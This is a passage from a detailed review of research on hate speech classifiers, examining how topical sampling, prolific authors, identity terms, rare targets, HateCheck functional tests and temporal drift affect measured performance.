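| Wikipedia comments | random | 9.5% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia comments | many topics | 6.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | random | 8.1% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | many topics | 9.3% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments | posts mentioning "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 |

Switching from a random to a topical sample lowered scores by 14 points on the Wikipedia comments and 5 on Civil Comments. Switching from Wikipedia to Civil Comments lowered them by 32 points with random samples and 23 with topical ones. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy.

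Razo and Kübler seem to understate the effect of sampling, however. They describe the difference between the two strategies as about 1%, compared with as much as 18 points among Wiegand and colleagues' datasets. The 1% figure is about right for the F1 of harmless posts, which is always high. But macro-F1, the measure Wiegand and colleagues used, falls by 6.6 points on the Wikipedia comments and 2.7 on Civil Comments when calculated from Razo and Kübler's results. The gap between the two sources is even larger, at 16 points with random samples.

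Part of the drop on the Wikipedia comments may come from having fewer abusive examples, since the topical samples held about 1,200 abusive comments each and the random ones about 1,900. That can't explain the drop on Civil Comments, where the topical samples held more abusive comments and still gave a lower score. The Civil Comments result also weakens Razo and Kübler's suggestion that the share of abusive posts is the best predictor of performance. A more likely reason for the lower scores is that the harmless posts in a topical sample deal with the same contested subjects as the abusive ones, so the topic no longer helps to tell them apart.

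The difference in source also includes differences in writing and labeling, since Wikipedia editors and newspaper readers write differently and the two collections have different labels. Razo and Kübler's hand-checked list of abusive words matched 64% of the abusive comments on Wikipedia but only 32% of those on Civil Comments, and that difference probably accounts for much of the gap. The automatically extended word list behind Wiegand and colleagues' figures for open abuse also matched 77% of the harmless Wikipedia comments when Razo and Kübler tried it. Those figures are therefore not very reliable as percentages, though they may still rank the datasets correctly.

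A more important limit of the experiment is that Razo and Kübler always tested a classifier on the kind of sample it was trained on, where shortcuts can even help. They left mixed tests to later work. The "Trump" samples, the narrowest of all, gave the best score on Civil Comments. The results show how difficult each kind of sample is, but they don't contradict the false alarms on football tweets.

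### A few prolific authors

Authors can become shortcuts in the same way as topics. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, downloaded the 14,949 tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset that were still online. One user had written 44% of the sexist tweets, and another had written 96% of the racist ones. Together, the two wrote 65% of all the hateful tweets.

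A rule that flagged those two accounts and labelled everyone else harmless would have a macro-F1 of 87%, according to Arango and colleagues, or about 84% when calculated from the shares they report. Both figures are higher than the scores of the two neural classifiers they examined, after they corrected errors in how other researchers had tested those classifiers.

Those errors inflated scores without any fault in the data. One classifier learns word vectors with a recurrent network and passes them to a set of decision trees. Its developers had learned the vectors from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues used only the training tweets, macro-F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1. The other classifier is a recurrent network that processes each tweet in both directions. Before splitting the data, its developers had tripled the hateful tweets to balance the classes, so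 copies of the same tweet could land in both the training and test sets. Splitting first lowered macro-F1 from 94.5 to 79.6.

Arango and colleagues then simplified the task to hateful or not and split the tweets so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 dropped to 43.9 for the tree-based classifier and 34.9 for the two-way network, which found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. Judging from the reported precision and recall, slightly more than half of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that flagged nothing would score about 32. The network had therefore learned almost nothing that worked on new authors.

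Arango and colleagues' test was unusually hard. At least 85% of the tweets in each class had to stay in the training set, and one person had written nearly all the racist ones, so the test set could include racist tweets only from the handful of other authors. When Chaudhry and Lease (2020) repeated the comparison in *You Are What You Tweet*, only six racist tweets were still online, so they used only the sexist and harmless ones. With the tree-based classifier, splitting by author instead of by tweet reduced macro-F1 from 80.3 to 61.1, and F1 for sexist tweets from 70.7 to 37.8. The drop is smaller than in the earlier test but still large.

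On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, the same change lowered macro-F1 only slightly, from 69.9 to 68.8. The 1,118 hateful tweets that Chaudhry and Lease could retrieve from that dataset came from 566 people, so a classifier gained little from recognising an author. Dependence on a few authors is therefore a serious fault of one very popular dataset, but not of hate speech datasets in general.

Chaudhry and Lease also gave the classifier each author's 20 latest tweets. On Waseem and Hovy's data, this raised macro-F1 by 7 points when the data was split by tweet, but by only 2.5 when it was split by author. Most of the apparent benefit came from testing on people whose tweets were also in the training data.

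### Did a smaller, more varied dataset work better?

Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class, and added the hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset under the same limit. The repaired dataset had 7,006 tweets, less than half the original number. They trained both classifiers on each version and tested them on 9,000 tweets from HatEval. With the repaired data, F1 for the hateful class rose from 21.1 to 52.8 for the tree-based classifier and from 21.6 to 62.3 for the two-way network.

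This is weaker evidence than it first appears that variety matters more than size, because 3,783 of the HatEval tweets (42%) are hateful. On such a test set, a program can get a high F1 simply by flagging a lot of tweets.

| Classifier | Training data | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | F1 for hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based | original | 12.5% | 4.1% | 21.1 |
| Tree-based | repaired | 64.4% | 57.6% | 52.8 |
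| Two-way network | original | 13.2% | 6.5% | 21.6 |
| Two-way network | repaired | 87.3% | 67.5% | 62.3 |
| Program that flags everything | none | 100% | 100% | 59.2 |

The tree-based classifier with repaired data did worse than flagging everything, and the two-way network did only slightly better. Precision fell from 69.1 to 44.8 for the tree-based classifier and from 59.5 to 48.4 for the network.

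The gap between the two flagging rates is more informative than F1. For the tree-based classifier, the gap went from about 8 points to 7, so the classifier flagged far more hateful and harmless tweets but showed no sign of getting better at telling them apart. For the two-way network, the gap grew from 7 points to 20, which looks like an improvement. Macro-F1 rose for both, from 47.5 to 51.6 for the tree-based classifier and from 47.2 to 54.1 for the network.

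It isn't clear what caused the improvement, because Arango and colleagues both limited prolific authors and added hateful tweets from a new source, and did not test the two changes separately on HatEval. The share of hateful tweets in the training data also rose from 32% to 42%, which may be why the classifiers flagged so many more tweets. Arango and colleagues took only hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, so its vocabulary, including slurs and insults, now occurred mostly in tweets labelled as hateful. That vocabulary could easily have become a new shortcut, one that helps on HatEval because many of the tweets there are about women.

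The author limit did not make the dataset fully independent of its authors, either. When Chaudhry and Lease tested the tree-based classifier on what was left of the repaired dataset, splitting by author instead of by tweet still lowered macro-F1 from 82.0 to 75.7. Arango and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that one dataset can be twice as large as another and no better, but weak evidence that any particular fix works.

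### Identity terms and neutral examples

Group names are especially bad shortcuts because they cause false alarms on posts about the people a classifier should protect. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, noticed that a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, a PMI of about 2.6. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

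The Wikipedia comments are a boosted random sample, and nobody searched for identity terms, so focused sampling probably isn't the main reason this time. People on the discussion pages seem to have used "gay" more often as an insult than neutrally. A larger sample of the same pages would therefore contain more neutral uses, but in about the same proportion.

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and found those most over-represented in toxic comments. For each of these, they added harmless text containing the term until the share of toxic examples among texts with that term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and a check of 1,000 examples confirmed this for 99.5%. They added 4,620 examples to 127,820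 comments, an increase of less than 4%.

They also trained a control model with 4,620 random examples from Wikipedia articles, to separate the effect of adding the right data from that of simply adding more. They tested all the models on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___".

The main measure was how unevenly false alarms fell on the different terms. For each term t, Dixon and colleagues took the difference between the false positive rate for sentences with that term and the rate for all sentences, and added up the differences:

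Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags. The total unevenness in FPR across the 51 terms was 74.1 for the original models and 52.9 for the models with targeted examples, a 29% reduction. It was 77.7 for the control models, which had the same number of random examples instead. The sum for a single model can't exceed 51, so the published totals probably add up the results of all ten models of each kind.

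The fix did almost no harm to performance on ordinary comments. Dixon and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, and it fell from 0.960 to 0.959. Because AUC was nearly the same before and after the fix, the usual test could barely detect the problem.

This is among the clearest evidence on whether classifiers need more examples or different ones, because the two sets of added examples were the same size and came from the same source. But it applies only to one kind of error, the templates are much simpler than real comments, and the method works only for terms that someone has thought to list. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later moved from templates to a large test set of real online comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

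Larger datasets and pretrained models have not removed the problem. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on about 269,000 comments from Civil Comments. The researchers had a language model propose patterns that might serve as shortcuts and kept those statistically associated with a label. They then had comments rewritten without the pattern to see whether the predicted toxicity fell. It fell for all ten patterns tested, including six with identity terms. Rewriting a comment can change other things too, and the researchers often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits on each pattern's own effect.

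BERT classified 93% of comments correctly overall. Ravuru and Srivastava also divided the comments into 16 groups, toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities, and BERT's accuracy in its worst group was only 59%. RoBERTa's was 56%, so its extra pretraining did not help. Retraining just the last layer of each model on a more balanced selection of comments raised worst-group accuracy to about 72% for both.

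They also found that PMI would have missed the shortcut, because the ten words with the highest PMI in these comments were all insults and none named any of the eight identities. Lists like Wiegand and colleagues' are useful when a topic dominates a dataset, but when open insults are common, those insults can push subtler shortcuts off the list.

Suppressing identity terms can make a classifier miss real attacks, because those contain the terms too. Ravuru and Srivastava tested another correction method, first with their ten patterns and then with the ten words with the highest PMI. For each of the eight identities, the version with their patterns was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Dixon and colleagues had not seen this trade-off. In their experiment, misses became slightly more even across terms, perhaps because they added harmless examples and left the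 toxic ones in place.

Commercial services make similar errors. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them in 2024 and found that they often relied on identity terms. In one test with 400 short statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. Those statements came from a larger collection that consists largely of machine-written text about minority groups. Across the whole collection, Google's service flagged 39% of harmless statements. Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged only 1% but missed 75% of the hateful ones. The companies disclose little about their models and training data, so outsiders can't tell how many of these errors come from too few neutral examples and how many from the threshold for flagging a post.

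## Why classifiers miss unfamiliar targets and wording

In hate speech datasets, a few target groups and phrasings account for most of the hateful examples, and many others have only a handful each. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 posts in a dataset are hateful, with the same mix of targets as HateXplain. The three most frequent groups would be the targets of 444 hateful posts, while the ten least frequent would share 27, an average of fewer than three each. If the developer kept a fifth of the posts for testing, the classifier would train on about two hateful examples for each of those ten groups.

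Labelling more posts from the same source fixes this very slowly. At a rate of 2.7 hateful posts about a given rare group per 10,000 labelled posts, finding 50 takes about 185,000 labelled posts. The developer may not notice the problem, because a classifier that missed every hateful post about that group would lose less than 0.3 percentage points of recall.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained BERT on a dataset with target labels and measured its accuracy on 15 groups. These are nine of them:

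| Group attacked | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 73% |
| Black people | 1,580 | 81% |
| Gay people | 580 | 67% |
| Immigrants | 545 | 66% |
| South Asian people | 274 | 86% |
| Gay men | 217 | 43% |
| Black women | 144 | 41% |
| East Asian people | 144 | 74% |
| Hispanic people | 57 | 60% |

The two worst results are for groups with few examples, and accuracy on hate against Black people rose when Shah and colleagues added more examples of it. But across all 15 groups, the rank correlation between number of examples and accuracy is only about 0.36, which could easily be chance with so few groups. East Asian people and Black women had the same number of training examples, and hate against each group had a similar amount of vocabulary in common with the rest of the dataset, yet accuracy differed by 33 points. Some groups may have had as few as 25 test posts,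 so the individual percentages are rough. The posts are also unusual because annotators wrote them to be difficult for classifiers.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a classifier's performance against the number of labelled examples it trained on. For hate speech, the curve usually rises steeply and then flattens early. In *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Rizoiu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression model designed by Davidson and colleagues on different shares of a Twitter dataset. The model reached a macro-F1 of almost 70 with a tenth of the training tweets (about 2,000 at most) and 75.8 with all of them, a gain of about six points from ten times as much labelled data.

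In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT-type models on much smaller training sets. They drew samples of 10 to 2,000 posts from datasets in five languages, with ten samples of each size. The table gives the average macro-F1 on held-out posts from the same dataset, for models pretrained on the dataset's language.

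| Language | 20 posts | 200 posts | 2,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50 | 72 | 84 |
| Portuguese | 46 | 67 | 73 |
| Italian | 40 | 73 | 79 |
| Arabic | 48 | 66 | 72 |
| Hindi | 47 | 55 | 60 |

Increasing the training set from 20 posts to 200 added 20 points on average, while increasing it from 200 to 2,000 added only 7. A random sample of 200 posts from these datasets contains about 25 to 84 hateful ones, so most of the gain came from a few dozen examples of hate.

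Röttger and colleagues described the curves with the equation

macro-F1 = β₀ + β₁ ln N

where N is the number of training posts. Each doubling of N then adds the same amount, β₁ ln 2. For the Spanish model β₁ was 0.079, so each doubling should add about 5.5 points and each tenfold increase about 18. The actual tenfold gains were 22 points and then 12, which means the curve flattened even faster than the equation implies.

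They concluded that the posts in each dataset are too similar to be worth labelling in full. That is plausible, but inconsistent labels would also flatten a curve, because a classifier can't learn to predict annotators' arbitrary decisions. The curves also measure average performance on posts from the same source, so a flat curve would look much the same whether or not the classifier was missing nearly all hate against groups that rarely appear in the data.

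### Training on one target and testing on another

The long tail wouldn't matter much if hate against one group resembled hate against another. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested this by building a separate English collection for each of ten target groups, including women, Jews, Muslims and Arabs, and white people. They trained a small BERT-type model on each collection and tested it on all ten. Hateful posts made up 30% of every collection and came in equal numbers from the same four datasets, so differences in the share or definition of hate can't explain much of any drop in performance.

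Classifiers often had an F1 above 70 for hateful posts when they were trained and tested on the same target, and below 40 when the target changed. A program that flags everything would score 46 on these test sets. Classifiers transferred best between targets in the same category, such as two ethnic groups. They transferred worst from race or religion to gender and sexuality. Transfer between race and religion was better, perhaps because hateful posts often treat Muslims and Arabs as the same people and attack Jews on both racial and religious grounds. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalised made less difference than its category.

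Differences in vocabulary help explain the drop. "Oven" and "gas" were among the words most typical of hate against Jews, "bomb" of hate against Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people. These are ordinary words, and training on hate against women would not teach a classifier to associate "oven" with hate.

Two details of the experiment make the size of the drop uncertain. First, the training collections ranged from about 28,000 posts for women to 1,800 for Christians. Yoder and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since models trained on small collections still did well on related groups. Second, they used some hateful posts twice when a dataset had too few about a group. If they made the copies before splitting off the test posts, as their description suggests, some test posts were also in the training set, which would inflate the scores for matching targets.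 The experiment is still the best evidence that a change of target alone seriously harms classifier performance.

*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, November 2026) reports a similar drop when models trained on general hate were tested on misogyny. Gajewska fine-tuned two BERT-type models on posts that moderators had removed from a Polish social network, along with harmless ones. F1 was 87.5 and 83.0 on held-out posts from that network, but only 56.8 and 50.7 on comments about a female celebrity, where the task was to find misogyny and gender stereotypes. One model did worse on the misogynistic comments, and the other did worse on the neutral ones.

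Drops of more than 30 points exaggerate the effect of the target, because the misogyny comments were harder to classify anyway. The same two models reached only 75.3 and 76.0 even after training on comments from the same celebrity controversy. Training on general hate instead gave scores about 19 and 25 points lower. Some of that difference must come from the change of platform to Facebook and from different labelling, since two language models labelled the comments and an expert settled their disagreements. The numbers are also unreliable, because the test set had only 174 comments and the reported training, validation and test sets add up to 1,041 comments, although the whole dataset has 867.

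Gajewska also tested a Polish model already trained on a broader range of harmful content. It scored 68.6 on the misogyny comments without further training, which suggests that broader training data helps even when none of it comes from the new source.

### Rare words and unfamiliar regions

The simplest kind of unfamiliar wording is a word that rarely appears in the training posts. A word-count model may base the word's weight on one or two posts that happened to be hateful. A BERT-type model breaks an unknown word into pieces and uses what it learned about those pieces in pretraining. This helps, but often not enough for new slang or a local slur. People who disguise their words make the problem worse by turning common words into rare ones.

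Developers can't list every kind of unfamiliar post in advance. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, found a way to test on unfamiliar posts without such a list:

1. Fine-tune a model on a dataset, and extract the vector of numbers that it uses to represent each post just before it chooses a label. Posts that look similar to the model have similar vectors.
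2. Group the vectors into clusters.
3. Put whole clusters into the test set and train a new model on the rest. The test set is always 10% of the posts, and each label is equally common in both parts.

The harsher of two ways to split the data by cluster puts the test clusters as far as possible from the training clusters. On a dataset of 22,317 Reddit posts, four BERT-type models had an F1 for hate of about 82 with a random split, but mostly between 0 and 25 with this one. Flagging every post as hate would give 38. On HateXplain, macro-F1 fell by around 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below.

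The models trained on the harsh HateXplain split still did about as well as usual on a separate random sample of posts, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain their failures. They had enough examples to learn the common cases, but those examples helped little with the kinds of posts missing from the training data.

Züfle and colleagues looked for features of a train-test split that went with a large drop in performance. On HateXplain, the drop was larger when the test posts shared fewer words with the training posts (a correlation of −0.51) and when they contained more rare words (0.44). On the Reddit posts, the only significant correlation was with the number of keyword categories that were scarce in training (0.47). Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so unfamiliar vocabulary is only part of the problem.

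These scores are close to a worst case, and Züfle and colleagues say the scores probably underestimate performance on real posts. The method may also select borderline posts for testing. On HateXplain, one of the harsh splits took its test posts from an area between the hateful and harmless regions, where annotators may well have disagreed about the labels. If so, some of the failures come from doubtful labels rather than unfamiliar wording.

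### What HateCheck tests

An ordinary test set contains too few unusual posts to show which kinds a classifier gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote such posts as functional tests. Each test is a set of short cases that checks one ability. They listed 59 abilities based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that work on online hate, then kept the 29 they could test with clearly labelled cases. Eighteen tests contain hateful cases, and the other eleven contain harmless cases that look similar. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants".

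Most cases come from templates with a blank for naming one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled every case. If fewer than four agreed with a case's intended label, the team removed that case and all others from the same template. That left 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful.

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset and another on Founta and colleagues'. They also tested two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table leaves out SiftNinja, which flagged only 9% of the hateful cases.

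| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group, stated openly | hateful | 89% | 91% | 99% |
| Implicit derogation | hateful | 71% | 61% | 85% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | harmless | 21% | 59% | 84% |
| Positive statements that name a group | harmless | 22% | 53% | 54% |
| Negated hate | harmless | 13% | 12% | 4% |
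| Quoting hate to condemn it | harmless | 27% | 33% | 16% |
| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 40% | 33% | 28% |

The two BERT models had a macro-F1 of about 70 on held-out tweets from the datasets they were trained on. On HateCheck they classified 63% and 60% of cases correctly, less than the 69% they would have gotten by labeling every case hateful.

All three systems in the table failed on negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", but probably for different reasons. The model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets also flagged about four in five neutral statements, such as "I live with two Muslims". It seems to have treated almost any mention of a group as hate, so its result on negated hate is weak evidence of how it handles negation. Perspective classified 84% of the neutral statements correctly but only 4% of the negated ones, so it seems much more likely to have responded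 to the hostile words than to the mention of a group.

Implicit hate is conveyed without slurs or abusive words, for example through a stereotype or sarcasm. HateCheck's implicit cases, such as "I'd rather die than date" a member of some group, are fairly obvious to a person. Classifiers' accuracy on them was still 13 to 24 points lower than the average for the three tests of open derogation. Real implicit hate is often much subtler, and Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, so the true gap is probably larger.

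Reclaimed slurs give the clearest sign that the training data matters. The BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets correctly classified 17 of 19 friendly uses of a variant of the n-word, while the one trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets got all 19 wrong. Because of how Davidson and colleagues chose and labelled their tweets, their data should contain far more examples of that word with a label other than hate. But what the Davidson model learned about that word did not carry over to two homophobic slurs, and it got every friendly use of them wrong.

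The results also varied by target, although the sentences differed only in the name of the group. The model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets was right in 35% of the cases about women and 69% to 74% of those about each other group. The model trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets did worst on cases about disabled people, at 37%. Too few examples could explain that result, because disability is rare in hate speech datasets. Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the result on women, who are among the most common targets, but labelling could explain it. The HateCheck team counted Davidson and colleagues' "offensive" class as not hateful, so if annotators had put many sexist tweets in that class, the model would have learned that sexist abuse isn't hate. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group, so uneven results are avoidable.

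HateCheck is more useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses than for showing that it works. A classifier that scores well may still fail on real posts, because the test cases average about nine words, cover seven groups, and have no surrounding conversation.

### When more training data lowers the score

Some of the strongest evidence against simply collecting more of the same kind of data comes from combining HateCheck with learning curves. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides tests like HateCheck's in ten languages, but omits those on reclaimed slurs, which many of the languages lack. In the learning-curve experiment, Röttger and colleagues ran these tests on the same models they had tested on held-out posts. The table shows macro-F1 for a multilingual model fine-tuned first on 20,000 English examples and then on 20 or 2,000 posts in the test language.

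| Language | Hateful share of dataset | Held-out posts, 20 → 2,000 | HateCheck, 20 → 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.5% | 66 → 82 | 83 → 80 |
| Italian | 41.8% | 63 → 77 | 79 → 75 |
| Portuguese | 31.5% | 63 → 72 | 76 → 76 |
| Arabic | 22.5% | 52 → 70 | 60 → 31 |
| Hindi | 12.3% | 52 → 60 | 57 → 33 |

Adding training posts steadily improved scores on the usual test in every language. It did not improve scores on HateCheck, and in Arabic and Hindi it left the model almost useless. For comparison, a program that never flags anything would score 23 on HateCheck.

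Röttger and colleagues blame narrow training data. Researchers built the Hindi dataset by searching for trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic one by searching for words connected with hatred between Islamic sects. Neither search would find much hate against disabled people, for example. But the Arabic and Hindi datasets also had the lowest shares of hateful posts, while about 70% of HateCheck cases are hateful. Fine-tuning on mostly harmless posts makes a model flag fewer posts, whatever the topic, and these models did drift towards labelling everything harmless. Narrow topics and a low share of hate probably both contributed. Repeating the experiment with the same share of hate in every language would separate the two effects.

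The Spanish, Italian and Portuguese results have less of this ambiguity. There the share of hate was higher, the model didn't collapse, and 1,980 extra posts still didn't improve its handling of unfamiliar cases. Models not first trained on English did improve on HateCheck in these three languages, but only up to about 500 posts.

### Recent models on HateCheck

Large language models now classify nearly all HateCheck cases correctly. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four commercial models in September 2026, without fine-tuning them on labelled posts. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was 96.6% for DeepSeek Flash, 96.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash, 95.9% for Hy4 Preview and 95.3% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On the same measure, the two original BERT models scored 56% and 57%, and Perspective scored 69%. The test cases have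 been public for years, so the new models may have seen some of them in training, but that probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

The gap for women has shrunk but not disappeared. Wang and Song took the 325 hateful templates that exist for all seven groups and compared how often a model missed the version about women with how often it missed the other six. Hy4 missed the versions about women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the pattern appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the version about women.

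Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt did not reliably close the gap. It also made Hy4 worse at recognising hate against immigrants, because the definition mentions national origin but not immigration status. A lack of labelled examples is a poor explanation for these results, since nobody had fine-tuned the models on a small hate speech dataset for the test. The models seem to distinguish personal insults from attacks on a group differently when the targets are women.

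Disagreement over definitions also accounts for most of the errors that the four models share. All four got the same 26 cases wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced about three shared cases. In 24 of the 26, the text abuses an individual or a group that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, as in "You are human garbage." The models label these texts as hate speech and HateCheck doesn't, a disagreement that more training posts would not settle.

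Implicit hate is still harder to detect in some languages. Ng reports that, in one set of Southeast Asian tests modelled on HateCheck, OpenAI's o3 recognised 98% of openly dehumanising statements and 79% of implicit ones, while Gemini recognised 100% and 93%. A DeepSeek model recognised only 29% of the implicit cases, compared with 77% of direct threats. Prompt wording can help a little. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) found in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* that more detailed definitions improved small language models' handling of implicit hate, although the overall effect varied by model.

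Classifiers also have difficulty with reclaimed slurs in posts from outside HateCheck. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts, about half from Twitter, each labelled by at least five members of the group the slur targets. The systems' agreement with the majority label (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, with nearly every system at or below zero. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs in the study.

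The systems, of which GPT-4o is the best known, were old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. The annotators also had an advantage, because they assumed that the author belonged to the group when they gave the labels Chance and Chang used, and the text of a post often doesn't reveal that. When the same words are friendly from one person and hateful from another, a classifier that sees only the text will get some posts wrong no matter how many examples it has trained on.

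## What changes when the period, platform, language or country changes

A classifier can fail on posts from a new period, platform, language or country because its training data lacked the people, events and topics that the new posts mention. This is a change in p(x), the distribution of texts. It can also fail because people use the same words to mean something else, which changes p(y | x), the probability that a given text is hateful. Adding examples of the missing topics can fix the first problem. When a meaning has changed, the new examples contradict the old ones, so the classifier also needs some clue to when or where the author wrote the post.

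Hateful posts can also become rarer, which lowers precision and F1 even if the classifier is no worse. Accounting for this makes the results of several studies of ageing classifiers less alarming.

### New periods

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, trained two classifiers on 11,009 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, written between 2015 and 2017. One was a support vector machine, an older type of model, and the other was AlBERTo, a BERT-type model pretrained on Italian tweets. They tested both on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019.

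AlBERTo's macro-F1 fell from 68.0 in September, the first month, to 58.7 in February, the last. This is poor evidence that the classifier got worse, because the hateful share of the test tweets also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. The reported precision and recall imply that AlBERTo caught 54% of hateful tweets in September and 71% in February, while its false alarms rose from 17% to 24% of harmless tweets. If both rates had stayed at their September levels, the lower share of hateful tweets alone would have reduced macro-F1 to about 60. Florio and colleagues suspect that this share fell partly because of how the tweets were labelled, since the examples in the annotators' guidelines came from earlier years.

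Comparing classifiers trained on different data on the same test months avoids differences in prevalence between test sets. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over the months from October to February.

| Training data | Training tweets | Support vector machine | AlBERTo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 11,000 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| Previous month | 2,000 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Every month since September 2018 | 2,000–10,000 | 62.5 | 68.9 |
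| Previous month and 2015–2017 | 13,000 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| Every month since September 2018 and 2015–2017 | 13,000–21,000 | 62.5 | 67.8 |

Both models did better when trained on 2,000 recent tweets than on 11,000 old ones. Adding the old tweets to the recent ones barely changed the support vector machine's scores and slightly lowered AlBERTo's. Florio and colleagues conclude that AlBERTo's training data should be at most six months older than the posts it classifies. They could not have found a longer limit, because their recent data covered only six months and everything else dated from 2017 or earlier.

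Part of the advantage of recent data probably has little to do with topics. In February, the AlBERTo model trained on January's tweets caught only 34% of hateful tweets and flagged 4% of harmless ones, so it flagged tweets much less readily than the model trained on old tweets. Only 9.8% of its training tweets were hateful, compared with about 22% of the old ones. Raising the old model's threshold might have closed much of the gap. The old tweets were also shorter, because Twitter's data service had cut them off at 140 characters. Still, each recent tweet was far more useful for training than an old one, since a fifth as many produced a classifier that was at least comparable.

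To find out what people were newly talking about, Florio and colleagues ranked words by a weirdness index:

weirdness(w) = (share of w among all words in the new tweets) / (share of w among all words in the old tweets)

In January 2019 the top word was "sea", from Sea-Watch, an organisation whose rescue ship the Italian government refused to let into port. In November and December, words about the Global Compact for Migration, an international agreement, ranked high. Most topics lasted only a month. The words most typical of hateful tweets often referred to crimes, but the crimes varied. Drug dealing was prominent in November, and rape and killing were prominent in December.

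### Events and search terms

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) sorted the abusive and harmless posts in each dataset separately by date, then trained classifiers on the oldest 70% of each group and tested them on the newest 15%. This kept the share of abuse the same in the training and test sets. They compared the results with those from random splits. The table gives macro-F1 for RoBERTa on the English datasets and for BERT models on the others.

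| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish tweets with hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Chinese comments about gender | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| Founta and colleagues' tweets | under two weeks | 88.5 | 88.0 |

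Jin and colleagues found that longer periods generally went with larger drops in performance, but the Chinese dataset covers the longest period and had almost no drop. The collection method seems to matter more. The search terms for the Chinese dataset were lasting subjects such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", while Waseem and Hovy's included the hashtag of a cooking show. Tweets about that show appear in their dataset only from 2015, so a time-ordered split puts many of them in the test set and almost none in the training set.

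A version of RoBERTa already trained on eleven other datasets found 84% of the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset when the data was split at random, but only 40% when the data was split by time and the newest tweets were used for testing. Its precision rose from 83% to 88%, so it was mainly missing abuse rather than raising false alarms. Most errors on the newest tweets involved the television show My Kitchen Rules. These tweets were not harder in general, since a language model that classified tweets from instructions alone scored 71.5 on them and 64.3 on the random test set.

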